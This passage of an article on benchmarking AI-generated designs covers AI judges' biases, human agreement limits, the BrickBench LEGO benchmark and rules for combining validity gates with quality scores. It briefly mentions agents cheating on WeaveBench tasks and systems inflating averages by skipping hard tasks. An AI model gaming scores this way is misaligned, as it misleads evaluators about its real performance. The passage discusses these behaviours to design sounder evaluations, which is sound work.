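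Length can also sway a judge. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had AI judges choose whether a person's or an AI model's critique of a photograph would be more useful to the photographer. Shortening the AI critiques from 50–150 words to 30–60 reduced the share of judgements in their favour by 18.8 points with GPT-4o as judge, 12.4 with GPT-5.5, 7.8 with Claude Opus 5 and 6.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this drop may be deserved, since a shorter critique can contain less advice. Fronset found that its judges preferred longer answers for document analysis but shorter ones for identifying a language.

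A benchmark can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley–Terry model. The program then estimates the effect of a given difference in length, in rating points, and removes it from the comparison. Arena's *FAQ* calls this correction "style control" and lists the ease of adding such terms as one reason for using Bradley–Terry. The correction may also remove credit that a longer page has earned by being more complete.

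Visual polish is harder to correct for because it is part of design quality. Designers in the study by Peng and colleagues often preferred the more "modern" or "professional" of two screens when both were readable. Polish becomes a problem when it hides a fault, as with the attractive bathroom picture that accompanied a crude 3D model in the Remote Labor Index. A judge that sees only a screenshot cannot check whether the buttons work, so it helps to grade appearance separately and have a program or a person test whether the design works.

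A judge may also prefer the work of models from its own company. Li and colleagues' *AgencyBench* results show how hard this is to establish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the visual judge in two of the six categories, games and front-end development, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in those two and in none of the others. This pattern suggests favouritism, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judges the code, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tied for last place in front-end development. Gemini 3 Pro may instead have scored well because it builds better interfaces. Grading the same pages with another company's model would help to settle the question.

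*DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for charts and dashboards, takes this precaution and checks its results with judges from several companies. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked the tested models in the same order as people did. A judge could still add a few points to the scores of models related to it without changing the order.

### How closely judges agree with people

The most useful studies report both how well people agree with each other and how well the AI judge agrees with people. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) also reports both, for a system that suggests interface improvements.

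| Material | Measure | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile screens, free choice (*DesignPref*) | Same winner | 62.4% | 57.7% (GPT-5) |
| Web applications, labelled with rubrics (*WebDevJudge*) | Same verdict | 84.6% | 70.3% (GPT-4.1) |
| Suggested interface improvements | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.59 (GPT-5.5) |
| Charts and dashboards, specific rubric (*DV-World*) | Weighted kappa | 0.90 | 0.82 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

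The rows use different measures and tasks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. In every row, people agreed with each other more than with the judge. GPT-5.5, the newest judge in the table, improved on GPT-5.4, which had a kappa of 0.48 on the same task.

The study of interface improvements reports that GPT-5.5 reaches 82% of the human ceiling (0.59 divided by 0.72). This is probably too generous, because 0.59 is GPT-5.5's agreement with a majority vote, while 0.72 is the average agreement between two individual experts. A majority vote is usually less erratic than one person's opinion, so an expert would probably agree with it more than with another expert.

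AI judges can agree with people much less on finer points of layout. In *WebMMU* (2025), where models turn sketches into web pages, an AI judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking).

Professionals do not always share the crowd's preferences. For *WebDevJudge*, Li and colleagues had two experts re-examine 100 pairs of applications from WebDev Arena. The experts agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs and with the original voter on 53%. Without ties, the figures were 91% and 77%, so much of the disagreement was about whether either application was better. The original voters had written the requests themselves, so they may have known better than the experts what they wanted.

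When experts worked with a rubric, they agreed on 92% of pairs, ties included. In *WebVR*, rubrics also raised AI judges' agreement with interface experts from 64% to 87% when the judges saw both code and video. A rubric can raise agreement by making the question clearer or by replacing it with a narrower one. For example, if the rubric says a page needs generous white space, two designers can agree that it has enough even though one of them finds the page dull.

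### The limit set by taste

When designers disagree, a judge that gives a single verdict cannot agree with all of them. Suppose that in every pair of screens, 75% of designers prefer the same one. Two randomly chosen designers will then agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), almost exactly the rate that Peng and colleagues observed. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a randomly chosen designer 75% of the time.

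Suppose instead that designers are unanimous about a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two designers still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), but the best possible judge does no better, because any verdict on an evenly split pair matches only half the designers. The ceiling for *DesignPref* is therefore roughly between 62% and 75%, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. Without examples of a designer's choices, the four AI models tested as judges reached 54% to 58%. Much of their apparent error was unavoidable, but a judge giving every designer the same verdict could still have done better.

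The designers disagreed for understandable reasons. Peng and colleagues asked them to explain their choices on 106 pairs where those choices had split 55 to 45 or closer. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, and others wanted more information at once. Some found light colours trustworthy, and others thought dark ones looked premium. They also disagreed about decorative pictures and about whether one main button should dominate the screen. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and was only 54% to 57% for login pages, camera screens and media players.

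A judge can exceed the ceiling if it learns one person's taste. A small model trained on 360 of a designer's choices predicted that designer's other choices 60.2% of the time. The same kind of model trained on the choices of all 20 designers, with twenty times as much data, was right 57.5% of the time. This small gain suggests that some of the disagreement comes from stable personal taste, not carelessness.

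In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should preserve such differences. They had 28 creative professionals compare and rate AI-made landing pages, desktop applications, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The professionals agreed more on whether an output followed the request than on its visual appeal. They largely agreed about unreadable text and broken layouts, but once the work was competent, their rankings depended more on taste. One reviewer described an advertising image as "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

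An average doesn't show this kind of split. A page that everyone rates 3 out of 5 has the same mean as a page that half the reviewers rate 5 and the other half 1, although a client might love the second page and be indifferent to the first. Elo ratings can lose even more information. Suppose one designer ranks three pages A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three pages the same rating, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. Reporting the spread of opinions or separate ratings for different groups would preserve more information.

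### Measuring taste or recording popularity

Ratings plausibly measure something real about design. Professionals agree more often than they would by chance, and they share many standards, such as readable text and a clear layout. Rankings can also stay mostly the same when the data changes. Many WebDev Arena votes came from a few sample requests on its front page, such as one for a clone of the chat app WhatsApp. When Vichare and colleagues removed duplicates, the votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but only a few models changed rank.

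Contra Labs reports a correlation of 0.94 between rubric scores and designers' ratings of the competing systems. This is a strong result, but it is based on averages over many designs, where individual differences in taste largely cancel out. The systems' ratings also span about 800 points, so even a rough rubric would separate the best from the worst. The rubric may be much less useful for choosing between the leading systems or between two particular pages.

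One argument that ratings record popularity is that each rating summarises the choices of a particular group of voters, and a different group might choose differently. The votes can also depend on the website that collects them. LMArena acknowledges that any change to its interface can shift voting patterns, and it audits such changes before updating its leaderboard.

Popularity still matters for a public website that has to appeal to many visitors. But a voter who compares two pages cannot tell whether hundreds of other pages look the same. An AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026), describes a benchmark in which all 15 models met more than 90% of the criteria in each brief, yet their screens resembled one another more than they resembled human designs. Neither a rubric for the brief nor a vote between two pages compares a new page with those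 already in use, so a client who wants a distinctive brand would have to make that comparison separately.

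## BrickBench: validity, fidelity and design scored on the same LEGO models

*BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same LEGO builds separately for validity, match with the request and design, so its results show how far the three scores can differ. People who compare pictures of two designs can't see whether either would hold together, while a collision test doesn't check whether a build looks like, for example, a pelican.

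BrickBench was created because general-purpose agents had become too capable for an earlier benchmark. That benchmark comes from *BrickNet* (Kulits and Schmid, 2026), which trained language models to build LEGO objects and tested them on 512 captions of human-made objects with at most 100 parts each. GPT-5.6 Luna, which has no special training in LEGO, later scored 0.732 on an automatic measure of how well pictures of a build match its caption. The best of the specialised models scored 0.615, and the human-made objects scored 0.748.

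### Three settings and a building toolkit

BrickBench has 300 prompts, 100 for each of three settings.

| Setting | Parts the agent may use | Average prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | At most 400, from 14,441 types | 45 words |
| Set | 400 to 4,000, from the same types | 57 words |
| Alt-Build | Only the 783 pieces of one retail set, of 104 types | 31 words |

Each setting has ten prompts on each of ten subjects, such as castles, trains, animals and pirates. A language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers checked them. One Model prompt is "A pelican riding a bicycle". One Set prompt describes a dog in a small brown hat sitting calmly at a table in a burning room, with a coffee mug in front of it and flames climbing the curtains. The size limits for Set follow the BrickLink Designer Program, through which LEGO manufactures sets designed by fans.

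The agent writes a program that places the parts, using a toolkit called BrickAgent. The toolkit has functions to search the parts library, join parts by their connectors, combine sections and draw the build from any angle. The agent can also run the validity tests before submitting and see which parts caused any failures. It has up to 300 turns per prompt. The agent is told that experienced LEGO designers will compare its build with others by the standards of a published set, but an AI judge makes the comparisons used for the benchmark's ratings.

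### What the validator tests

A build is valid if it keeps to the part limits, has no collisions and stays at rest under simulated gravity. The validator uses the connectors that Kulits and Schmid marked on each part: studs, hinges, axles, ball joints and fixed joints, such as a tyre on a wheel. Two parts are connected if compatible connectors line up. Connected parts form a group, and a build may contain several groups because a scene may show separate objects.

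The collision test, like BrickWright's, shrinks each part's surface by 0.1 mm to allow for the tight fit of LEGO parts. A build with any remaining collision fails before the simulation starts.

For the stability test, the physics simulator PyBullet treats each group as a single rigid body of uniform density and applies gravity. The build fails if any point moves more than about 1.2 mm, three quarters of the height of a stud. A floating brick is its own group, so it drops and the whole build fails. The simulator uses high friction and no bouncing, so groups that rest on one another do not slide apart.

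### A list of questions and two comparisons

Kulits and colleagues measure how well a build matches its prompt using linked yes/no questions in the style of *Davidsonian Scene Graph*. A Set prompt has 24 questions on average. The vision model Gemma 4 31B receives the prompt and eight views of the build and answers all the questions at once. It is instructed not to assume that a detail is present just because it is in the prompt.

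An AI judge also compares pairs of builds that different agents made for the same prompt, using four views of each. It answers two questions:

- **Alignment:** Which build matches the prompt better? The judge sees the prompt and has to ignore build quality.
- **Design:** Which build is better designed by the standard of an official LEGO set? The judge does not see the prompt. It has to consider how well the agent used the pieces, not what the build depicts or how appealing it is.

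A judge that knew the prompt might choose a clumsy build because it includes more of the requested details. Hiding the prompt prevents this, but it also lets a well-made build of the wrong thing win.

The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the answers into one Elo rating for alignment and one for design. BrickBench uses nine agents to set the scale and rates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out later, against them.

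The question score and the two ratings do not depend on validity, so a build that would collapse can still score well on all three. A missing build lowers an agent's validity, but the agent's other scores come only from the builds it delivered.

### Results for eleven agents

The table shows results over all three settings. The last column is the average cost of one build.

| Agent | Valid | Questions satisfied | Alignment rating | Design rating | Cost |
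|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 95.4% | 1295 | 1299 | $4.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94.5% | 1301 | 1286 | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 92.3% | 1212 | 1287 | $6.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 90.8% | 1095 | 1108 | $16.47 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90% | 85.2% | 1040 | 1057 | $1.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 85.6% | 1005 | 1024 | $3.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 81.3% | 998 | 1015 | $0.71 |
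| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 85.9% | 1041 | 988 | $1.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 79.2% | 917 | 879 | $0.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 80% | 71.8% | 859 | 878 | $6.68 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92% | 59.0% | 750 | 753 | $0.54 |

The agents ran at different levels of reasoning effort, partly to limit costs, so the table compares particular set-ups as well as AI models.

With the toolkit, agents rarely fail the validity tests. Five delivered a valid build for every prompt, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the third-lowest design rating. The nine reference agents failed 137 times in 2,700 attempts. In 44 of those failures they delivered nothing. Of the other builds that failed, 41 were unstable, 31 had collisions and 21 broke the part limits.

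The best question score is also close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 93.3% of the questions in Set, so it still missed one or two of the 24 questions on a typical prompt. Every agent satisfied at least 91% of the questions about colour, but scores on texture questions ranged from 49% to 83%.

Design scores separate the agents more clearly. GPT-6 Astra scores about 545 points higher than GLM 5.3 Flash, the weakest of the nine reference agents, so the judge should prefer Astra's build in about 96% of comparisons.

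Design and alignment ratings can also diverge among strong agents. In Set, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost the same design rating (1316 and 1315), but Astra is 117 points ahead on alignment. The judge should therefore find Astra's build closer to the prompt about two thirds of the time. The benchmark's overall rating averages alignment and design, so that number alone doesn't show where Opus 5.5 falls behind.

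### Builds that satisfy one criterion and fail another

Kulits and colleagues also tested two older systems in the Model setting. One of them, BrickGPT, produced a valid build for all 100 prompts but satisfied only 2.4% of the questions.

*Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how BrickGPT avoids invalid builds. A language model proposes one brick at a time. If the brick lies outside the grid or overlaps another, the program discards it and the model generates a new one. Once the structure is complete, the program calculates the forces on every brick. If some bricks would come loose, it removes the earliest of them and every brick added after it, and the model continues from there.

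None of this helps BrickGPT build a recognisable pelican on a bicycle. It builds with eight types of rectangular brick in a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 units, and its training data covered 21 categories of object. Its builds in BrickBench had a single colour. If the judge can't recognise the pelican, the build also fails the questions about the pelican's beak and its position on the bicycle. The low score partly reflects prompts that BrickGPT wasn't designed to handle, but the validator detected no problem.

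The other older system, BrickNet-14B, followed prompts poorly but did better on design, which is rated with the prompt hidden. It satisfied 18.0% of the questions, and only 26% of its builds were free of collisions. Its alignment rating in Model was 485, far below the weakest agent's 816. Its design rating was 952, compared with 889 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 878 for GLM 5.3 Flash and 851 for Muse Spark 1.3. Only the lead over Muse is clearly larger than the margins of error. BrickNet learned from human-made models, so it may have picked up some of the ways people combine pieces, even though it often built the wrong object.

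Qwen 3.8 Flash had a high design rating of 1131 in Set, even though only 79% of its attempts there were valid. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were all valid, but its design rating was 963, so the judge should prefer Qwen's build in about 72% of comparisons between the two.

Qwen's Set builds were stable in 92.9% of cases and had almost no collisions, so instability and collisions can explain fewer than half of its 21 failures. In the rest, Qwen either delivered nothing or broke the part limits. Missing builds don't affect the design rating, so Qwen's rating does not mean that the judge preferred its invalid builds. An agent can get a good design rating even if it fails to deliver a usable result one time in five.

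Qwen's Set builds were also more fragmented, averaging 1,118 parts in 33 separate groups, compared with 698 parts in 3 groups for GPT-5.6 Sol. Loose groups that rest on each other pass the stability test, but in a physical model, bumping the table could knock them over.

### Removing the building tools

The clearest evidence that builds can look good without being valid comes from an experiment in which Kulits and colleagues took away BrickAgent, leaving the agents without the building functions or the validator. The agents kept the parts library and task requirements, and received a short introduction to the file format for LEGO models.

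| Agent | Tools | Valid | Colliding pairs per build | Separate groups | Questions satisfied | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | With | 100% | 0 | 2.2 | 95.4% | 1297 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Without | 40% | 7.2 | 6.1 | 94.0% | 1309 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | With | 100% | 0 | 4.6 | 79.2% | 898 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Without | Under 1% | 155.5 | 83.0 | 81.3% | 960 |

Without the tools, Luna made one valid build in 300 attempts. But its question score rose by 2 percentage points and its rating by 62 points, so the judge should prefer the builds made without the tools about 59% of the time. A judge working from pictures easily misses the faults that make a build invalid, because two bricks that occupy the same space can look like a neat joint.

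Kulits and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that having to make a buildable object limits what Luna can express. An agent that lets parts overlap can put a curved piece exactly where a cheek should be, while one that avoids collisions has to find a combination of parts that fits. Without the tools, Astra's question score fell slightly and its rating rose by less than the margin of error, so a more capable agent seems able to meet the constraint with little or no loss in appearance.

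However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. The instructions still required a valid build, but the agents could no longer check for one, and they also lost the functions for finding parts, joining them and viewing the result. Luna's builds may have improved because it no longer used its turns to repair collisions, or because BrickAgent's functions had led it to build simpler shapes.

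In the BrickWright experiment, the newer GPT-6 Luna resorted to building tiny LEGO models when it had only a validator, but not when it also had building functions. This suggests that a constraint limits an agent's work less when the agent gets more help in meeting it.

BrickGPT adds little to the evidence that validity can be enforced without much loss of fidelity, because Pun and colleagues calculated similarity to the prompt only for structures with no misplaced or colliding bricks. When they switched off the system's checks, the share of such structures fell from 100% to 37.2%, while an automatic similarity score barely changed (0.324 with the checks and 0.329 without). The comparison left out the invalid structures, which might have resembled the prompt more closely because the checks did not constrain them.

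A fairer test would give the agent all the building functions and tell one group of runs that parts may overlap.

### Whether people agree with the design judge

To check the design ratings, Kulits and colleagues recruited 102 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person saw 40 pairs of builds and chose the better design without seeing the prompt. The researchers converted the 4,080 judgements into ratings for the nine reference agents and compared these ratings with the AI judge's.

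Nine agents form 36 pairs, and people and the AI judge agreed on which agent was better in 34 of them. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked differently, is therefore (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.89.

This is good evidence for the order of the agents but weaker evidence for the size of the gaps between them, because the AI judge's preferences were more decisive than people's. The prediction that Astra would beat GLM in 96% of comparisons applies to the AI judge, and people would probably choose GLM's build more often than the judge would. The study also doesn't measure how often the judge and a person agree on a particular pair of builds.

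People also judged each build from four views. If the pictures hide a collision or a weak joint, neither people nor the AI judge can see it, so the two can agree closely while both miss the fault. Kulits and colleagues report no similar human check of Gemma's answers or the alignment ratings.

### Picking out the human design

In another study, five people familiar with LEGO design saw an agent's build next to a human-made one with a similar number of parts and had to say which a person had made. They chose correctly in 323 of 360 comparisons, or 90%. Of the nine agents, the raters mistook GPT-6 Astra's builds for human-made ones most often, in 4 of 21 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

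Kulits and colleagues interpret this result as a measure of design quality and conclude that agents fall short of human designers. They point to weaknesses in the agents' use of parts, proportions and surface detail. These are real aspects of design, but the raters had to identify the human build, not choose the one they liked better.

People can recognise AI-made work and still prefer it. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) paired 50 lesser-known works by famous artists with DALL·E 2 images in a similar style. A group of 127 people who didn't know that any of the pictures were AI-made preferred the AI-made ones. Another group of 137 identified the AI-made picture in each pair more often than chance. The AI-made pictures that people liked most also tended to be the easiest to recognise (a correlation of 0.42).

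The participants came from one university and looked at small pictures of paintings, so the study gives no reason to expect that people would prefer agents' LEGO builds. But it does show that people who can tell the difference don't necessarily think the work is worse.

The choice of human models is another problem. No human designs exist for the BrickBench prompts, so Kulits and colleagues drew models at random from the BrickNet collection and matched them only on part count. A rater who sees a pelican on a bicycle next to an espresso machine might guess from the subjects which one an AI made. A person designing for fun can also choose a subject that suits the available parts, while the agent has to build whatever the prompt asks for.

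The human designers may have had more freedom in construction too. Kulits and Schmid found many collisions between parts in the models they collected online. They made a collision-free subset, but its models have at most 100 parts. The human models that matched Set builds of 400 parts or more must therefore have come from the rest of the collection, and some might fail the validator that the agents had to satisfy. Luna's results without the tools suggest that this freedom could make models look better.

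The 360 comparisons also seem to include builds by BrickGPT and BrickNet-14B, which were probably easier to recognise than those of the leading agents. They could have raised the overall figure slightly, but they don't affect the result for GPT-6 Astra.

On its own, the study shows that agents' builds look different from human ones to people who know LEGO. Poorer design probably accounts for part of the difference. To measure how much, the researchers could commission human designs for the same prompts and part limits, run them through the validator, and ask people which build they prefer. Kulits and colleagues leave commissioning such designs to future work.

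### Weak joints and builds of the minimum size

The validator does not test how strongly the parts hold together. The simulator treats a connected group as one solid body, so a single stud can support any weight without coming loose.

*A Compiler for LEGO Models* (Maier, 2026) describes bricky, a newer checker that does estimate the grip of the studs. It assumes that one stud can hold 2.94 newtons, about the weight of 300 grams. Leverage can make even a light part exceed that limit. Suppose a single stud holds a horizontal arm that weighs 20 grams, with its centre of mass 10 cm beyond the edge of the brick underneath. The arm pivots on that edge, and the stud is 4 mm behind it. The stud would have to hold 25 times the arm's weight, or 4.9 newtons, so the arm would come off. BrickBench would pass the build as long as the base was heavy enough to stop the whole model from tipping.

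Maier notes that the grip between bricks varies with wear, colour and temperature, so a model that passes bricky's checks can still fall apart when someone handles it. BrickGPT's force calculation also accounts for friction between the bricks, but it covers only a few simple shapes. Kulits and colleagues left out a force model because no existing one works for LEGO parts in general, and using one would have excluded much of the parts library.

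The validator can also reject builds that would hold, because Kulits and Schmid left some connections out of their system, such as a tube pressed between four studs. If only such a connection holds a part in place, the validator treats the part as loose, and it falls in the simulation.

The Designer Program, which inspired the Set setting, uses more than software to assess designs. Blocks' *Submissions open for LEGO BrickLink Designer Program Series 10* says that stability and "legal" building techniques (those that don't strain the parts) are critical. According to LEGO's *Why BrickLink® Designer Program sets are 18+*, all sets go through a thorough design review for stability and consistency. BrickBench has no such review and doesn't test whether doors open or wheels turn, although moving parts were among the main weaknesses Liu and colleagues found in LMBuild.

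Passing the size limits can also mean less than it seems. Set is supposed to test whether agents can design on the scale of a full retail set, but most agents' builds cluster near the 400-part minimum. Muse Spark 1.3 used 500 parts on average and GPT-5.6 Luna 511, while GPT-6 Astra used 1,511 and GPT-6.1 Sol 1,625. In Alt-Build, the fixed inventory of 783 pieces hardly limits the number of parts, since no agent used more than 110 on average. The challenge there comes from the small choice of part types.

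Larger builds also tend to get higher design ratings. Ranking the eleven agents by their average number of parts gives almost the same order as ranking them by design, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in Set and 0.87 in Model. Larger builds may deserve their ratings, because more parts allow finer detail. But size may also sway both the AI judge and the human raters, much as length can sway judges of text. Size alone is not enough for a high rating, since BrickGPT's builds had 139 parts on average and the lowest design rating of all. Comparing only builds with similar numbers of parts would help separate the effect of good design from that of size.

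## Combining pass/fail checks and graded scores

BrickBench's separate columns show where each agent is weak, but they don't show which agent to use when one produces valid work more reliably and the other produces better work. To rank such agents in a single list, a benchmark has to combine the two results, and the order can depend on the method it uses.

### Five rules applied to two systems

Suppose two systems each attempt N tasks. For task i, vᵢ is 1 if the output is valid and 0 otherwise, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the output meets graded criterion j and 0 otherwise. The quality qᵢ is the share of the five criteria that the output meets.

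System A's outputs are always valid and have an average quality of 0.6. System B's outputs are valid 70% of the time, and its valid and invalid outputs both have an average quality of 0.8.

| Rule | Formula | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate columns | Σvᵢ / N and Σqᵢ / N | 100% and 0.60 | 70% and 0.80 | Neither |
| Valid outputs only | Σvᵢqᵢ / Σvᵢ | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
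| Gate | Σvᵢqᵢ / N | 0.60 | 0.56 | A |
| Weighted sum (w = 0.5) | Σ(w·vᵢ + (1 − w)·qᵢ) / N | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| Every criterion | Σ(vᵢ·Πⱼcᵢⱼ) / N | 7.8% | 22.9% | B |

Averaging over only the valid outputs removes the validity rate from the score. A system could then raise its average by submitting nothing on the tasks it does poorly on.

A gate gives credit for quality only to valid outputs. The gated score equals the validity rate times the average quality of the valid outputs. For B, this is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. B would score higher than A if more than 75% of B's outputs were valid.

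In a weighted sum, a high quality score can make up for a failed validity check. With equal weights, a typical invalid output from B still scores 0.4. A leads if validity has more than 40% of the weight, and B leads if it has less, so the choice of weights can decide which ranks first.

The last rule counts an output as a success only if it is valid and meets every graded criterion. TravelPlanner's final pass rate applies the same rule to hard constraints alone. The table assumes that outputs meet each criterion independently, so A succeeds 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time. If each output met either all five criteria or none, A would succeed on 60% of tasks and B on 56%, so average quality is not enough to predict the success rate.

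### Matching the rule to the use

If a user gets one output per task and can't use an invalid one, gated scores are the right ones to compare, because their average measures the average quality that the user receives. If invalid outputs also do harm, they should score below zero. For example, if each one scores −0.5, B's average falls to 0.56 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.41.

B becomes more attractive when a person can ask for several drafts and discard the invalid ones. With two drafts, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.3² = 91%, which gives an expected quality of 0.73. With three drafts, the expected quality is 0.78. A's expected quality stays at 0.6 if all its drafts are equally good.

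This calculation assumes that B's failures are independent from one draft to the next. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, ran coding agents three times on each of 242 tasks. The best combination, the model Kimi K3 with Codex as its harness (the software through which a model uses tools), succeeded in 39.3% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved 78% of tasks at least once and 6% all three times. It actually solved 57.3% at least once and 23.8% all three times. Failures tend to recur on the same tasks, so extra drafts help less than the calculation predicts.

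When safety is required, systems should meet a minimum validity rate before anyone compares their quality. A gate doesn't enforce that minimum. If B's quality rose to 0.9, its gated score would be 0.63 and it would overtake A, although 30% of its outputs would still be unsafe. The benchmark also needs enough tasks to show that a system meets the minimum. After 100 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure.

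### How benchmarks build gates

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses gates to stop agents from earning credit for work that only looks close to correct. In one task, the agent writes instructions for a milling machine. If the tool collides with something or gouges the part, the score is 0. Otherwise, a program compares the simulated part's surface with a reference:

score = 0.70 × (share within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

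A part with 80% of its surface within 0.3 mm of the reference and the rest within 2 mm scores 0.86. The weighted sum gives partial credit for accuracy, but accuracy cannot make up for a collision. *HEPTABench* (2026), a benchmark for high-energy physics, also applies a shared validity gate first, then gives partial credit by scoring each physical quantity separately.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can extract information into a prescribed data format. It multiplies the content scores by a factor that falls to zero if the response doesn't follow the format. It also has a gate for coverage, which is strict for text sources and softer for images and audio.

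A judge can also decide a pass/fail check. In WeaveBench, Li and colleagues set the final score to zero if the judge finds cheating, but the judge has to quote the evidence and be at least 85% confident. These safeguards matter because a single false finding removes all credit for a run.

*Benchy* (2026), a proposed common language for describing benchmarks, distinguishes three causes of a zero score: a valid but completely wrong output, an invalid output, and a crash. All three count as zeros in the average, but readers can use the records to recalculate the results under another rule.

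### WorldTravel and averages over feasible plans

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 travel-planning tasks in five European cities. A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint on time, such as booked entry slots, opening hours, minimum visit lengths and travel between stops. Only feasible plans receive an "optimality" score, which is the share of the remaining constraints they meet. These constraints cover choosing the right hotel and calculating the right prices. Programs can check them, so the optimality score involves little subjective judgement.

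The table shows results for people on a sample of 30 tasks and for three models from late 2025 on all 150 tasks. The last column is the product of the other two, which is how a gate would combine them.

| Planner | Feasible plans | Optimality of feasible plans | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.9% | 84.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 85.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.3% | 73.2% | 15.6% |
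| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | 83.8% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.2 matches people on optimality but produces a feasible plan less than half as often as they do. As with systems A and B, GPT-5.1 has better feasible plans than Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude has the higher gated score because more of its plans are feasible.

Averages over feasible plans can be based on very few plans. In a harder version of the benchmark, where agents had to read the information from screenshots of web pages, GPT-5.1's average optimality of 75% is based on four plans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60% is based on two.

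The models' averages also come from different tasks. Across the models, 36.3% of plans were feasible on tasks with six or seven hard constraints, but only 3.4% on tasks with ten or eleven. A weak model's feasible plans therefore come mostly from simple tasks, where choosing the hotel and adding up prices may also be easier. When Qu and colleagues tested the stability of TripScore's rankings, they reduced this problem by comparing each system with a reference system only on requests where both had produced a feasible plan. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer tasks to base it on.

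### What score to give an object that doesn't exist

Researchers who study CAD programs usually average quality over only the programs that produce an object. *EXPCONCAD* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports these averages and a second set that includes the failures. The evaluation used 200 descriptions that leave out details needed to build the object, such as where its holes go. A vision model graded each object from 0 to 10 on how well it matched its description. The table compares two ways of prompting Qwen3.5-27B.

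| Measure | Direct request | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that failed | 50.5% | 67.0% |
| Average grade, objects only | 4.68 | 5.18 |
| Average grade, failures included | 3.33 | 3.05 |
| Median Chamfer distance, objects only | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| Median Chamfer distance, failures included | 123.5 | 127.4 |

Step-by-step reasoning gets the better grade when only objects are scored, but the worse one when failures are included. Its Chamfer distance changes even more, from the best median among the five methods that used this model to the worst. More than half its programs failed, so the median that includes failures is a penalty value.

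A gate that multiplies failures by zero would not work for Chamfer distance, because a distance of zero means a perfect match. Liu and colleagues instead gave each failure the value at the edge of the worst tenth of valid outputs. For the grades in the table, that value is about 2 out of 10. This is lenient, because about a tenth of the valid outputs then score no better than a program that produced nothing. If failures were graded zero, the direct request would average 2.32 and step-by-step reasoning 1.71, so the direct request would lead by more.

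Whether the average includes failures hardly matters when they are rare. The researchers' own system, which repairs programs that don't run, failed on only 2% of descriptions. Its average grade was 6.34 for the objects it produced and 6.26 with failures included.

### Requiring every rubric item

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 644 tasks from consumer, business and office settings. An AI judge grades all but 30 of them using rubrics whose items are worth one to three points each. The agent succeeds on one of these tasks only if it meets every item, regardless of the item's points. The tasks have ten items on average, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 58.5% of the tasks. Many of the failed runs were partly complete.

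This rule suits work that is unusable if anything is missing, but it magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of the items an agent had met, a flawless run on a ten-item task would pass only 82% of the time. When five AI judges marked the same runs, all five agreed on 86.3% of items. If the disagreements were spread at random, only about 23% of ten-item tasks would have no disputed items.

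Lu and colleagues also combine requirements, but make the graded one more tolerant. A patch has to pass every test and then a quality gate. For the gate, a judge scores the patch three times, each time giving 0 to 2 points for clarity, design and fit with the existing code. The median total must be at least 3 out of 6, and no category may receive a 0 more than once, so one unusually harsh set of marks can't fail an otherwise acceptable patch.

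### Fitting the weights to experts

In TripScore, Qu and colleagues used travel specialists' choices to set the weights. The score of a plan is:

R = F + C + w₃S + w₄P

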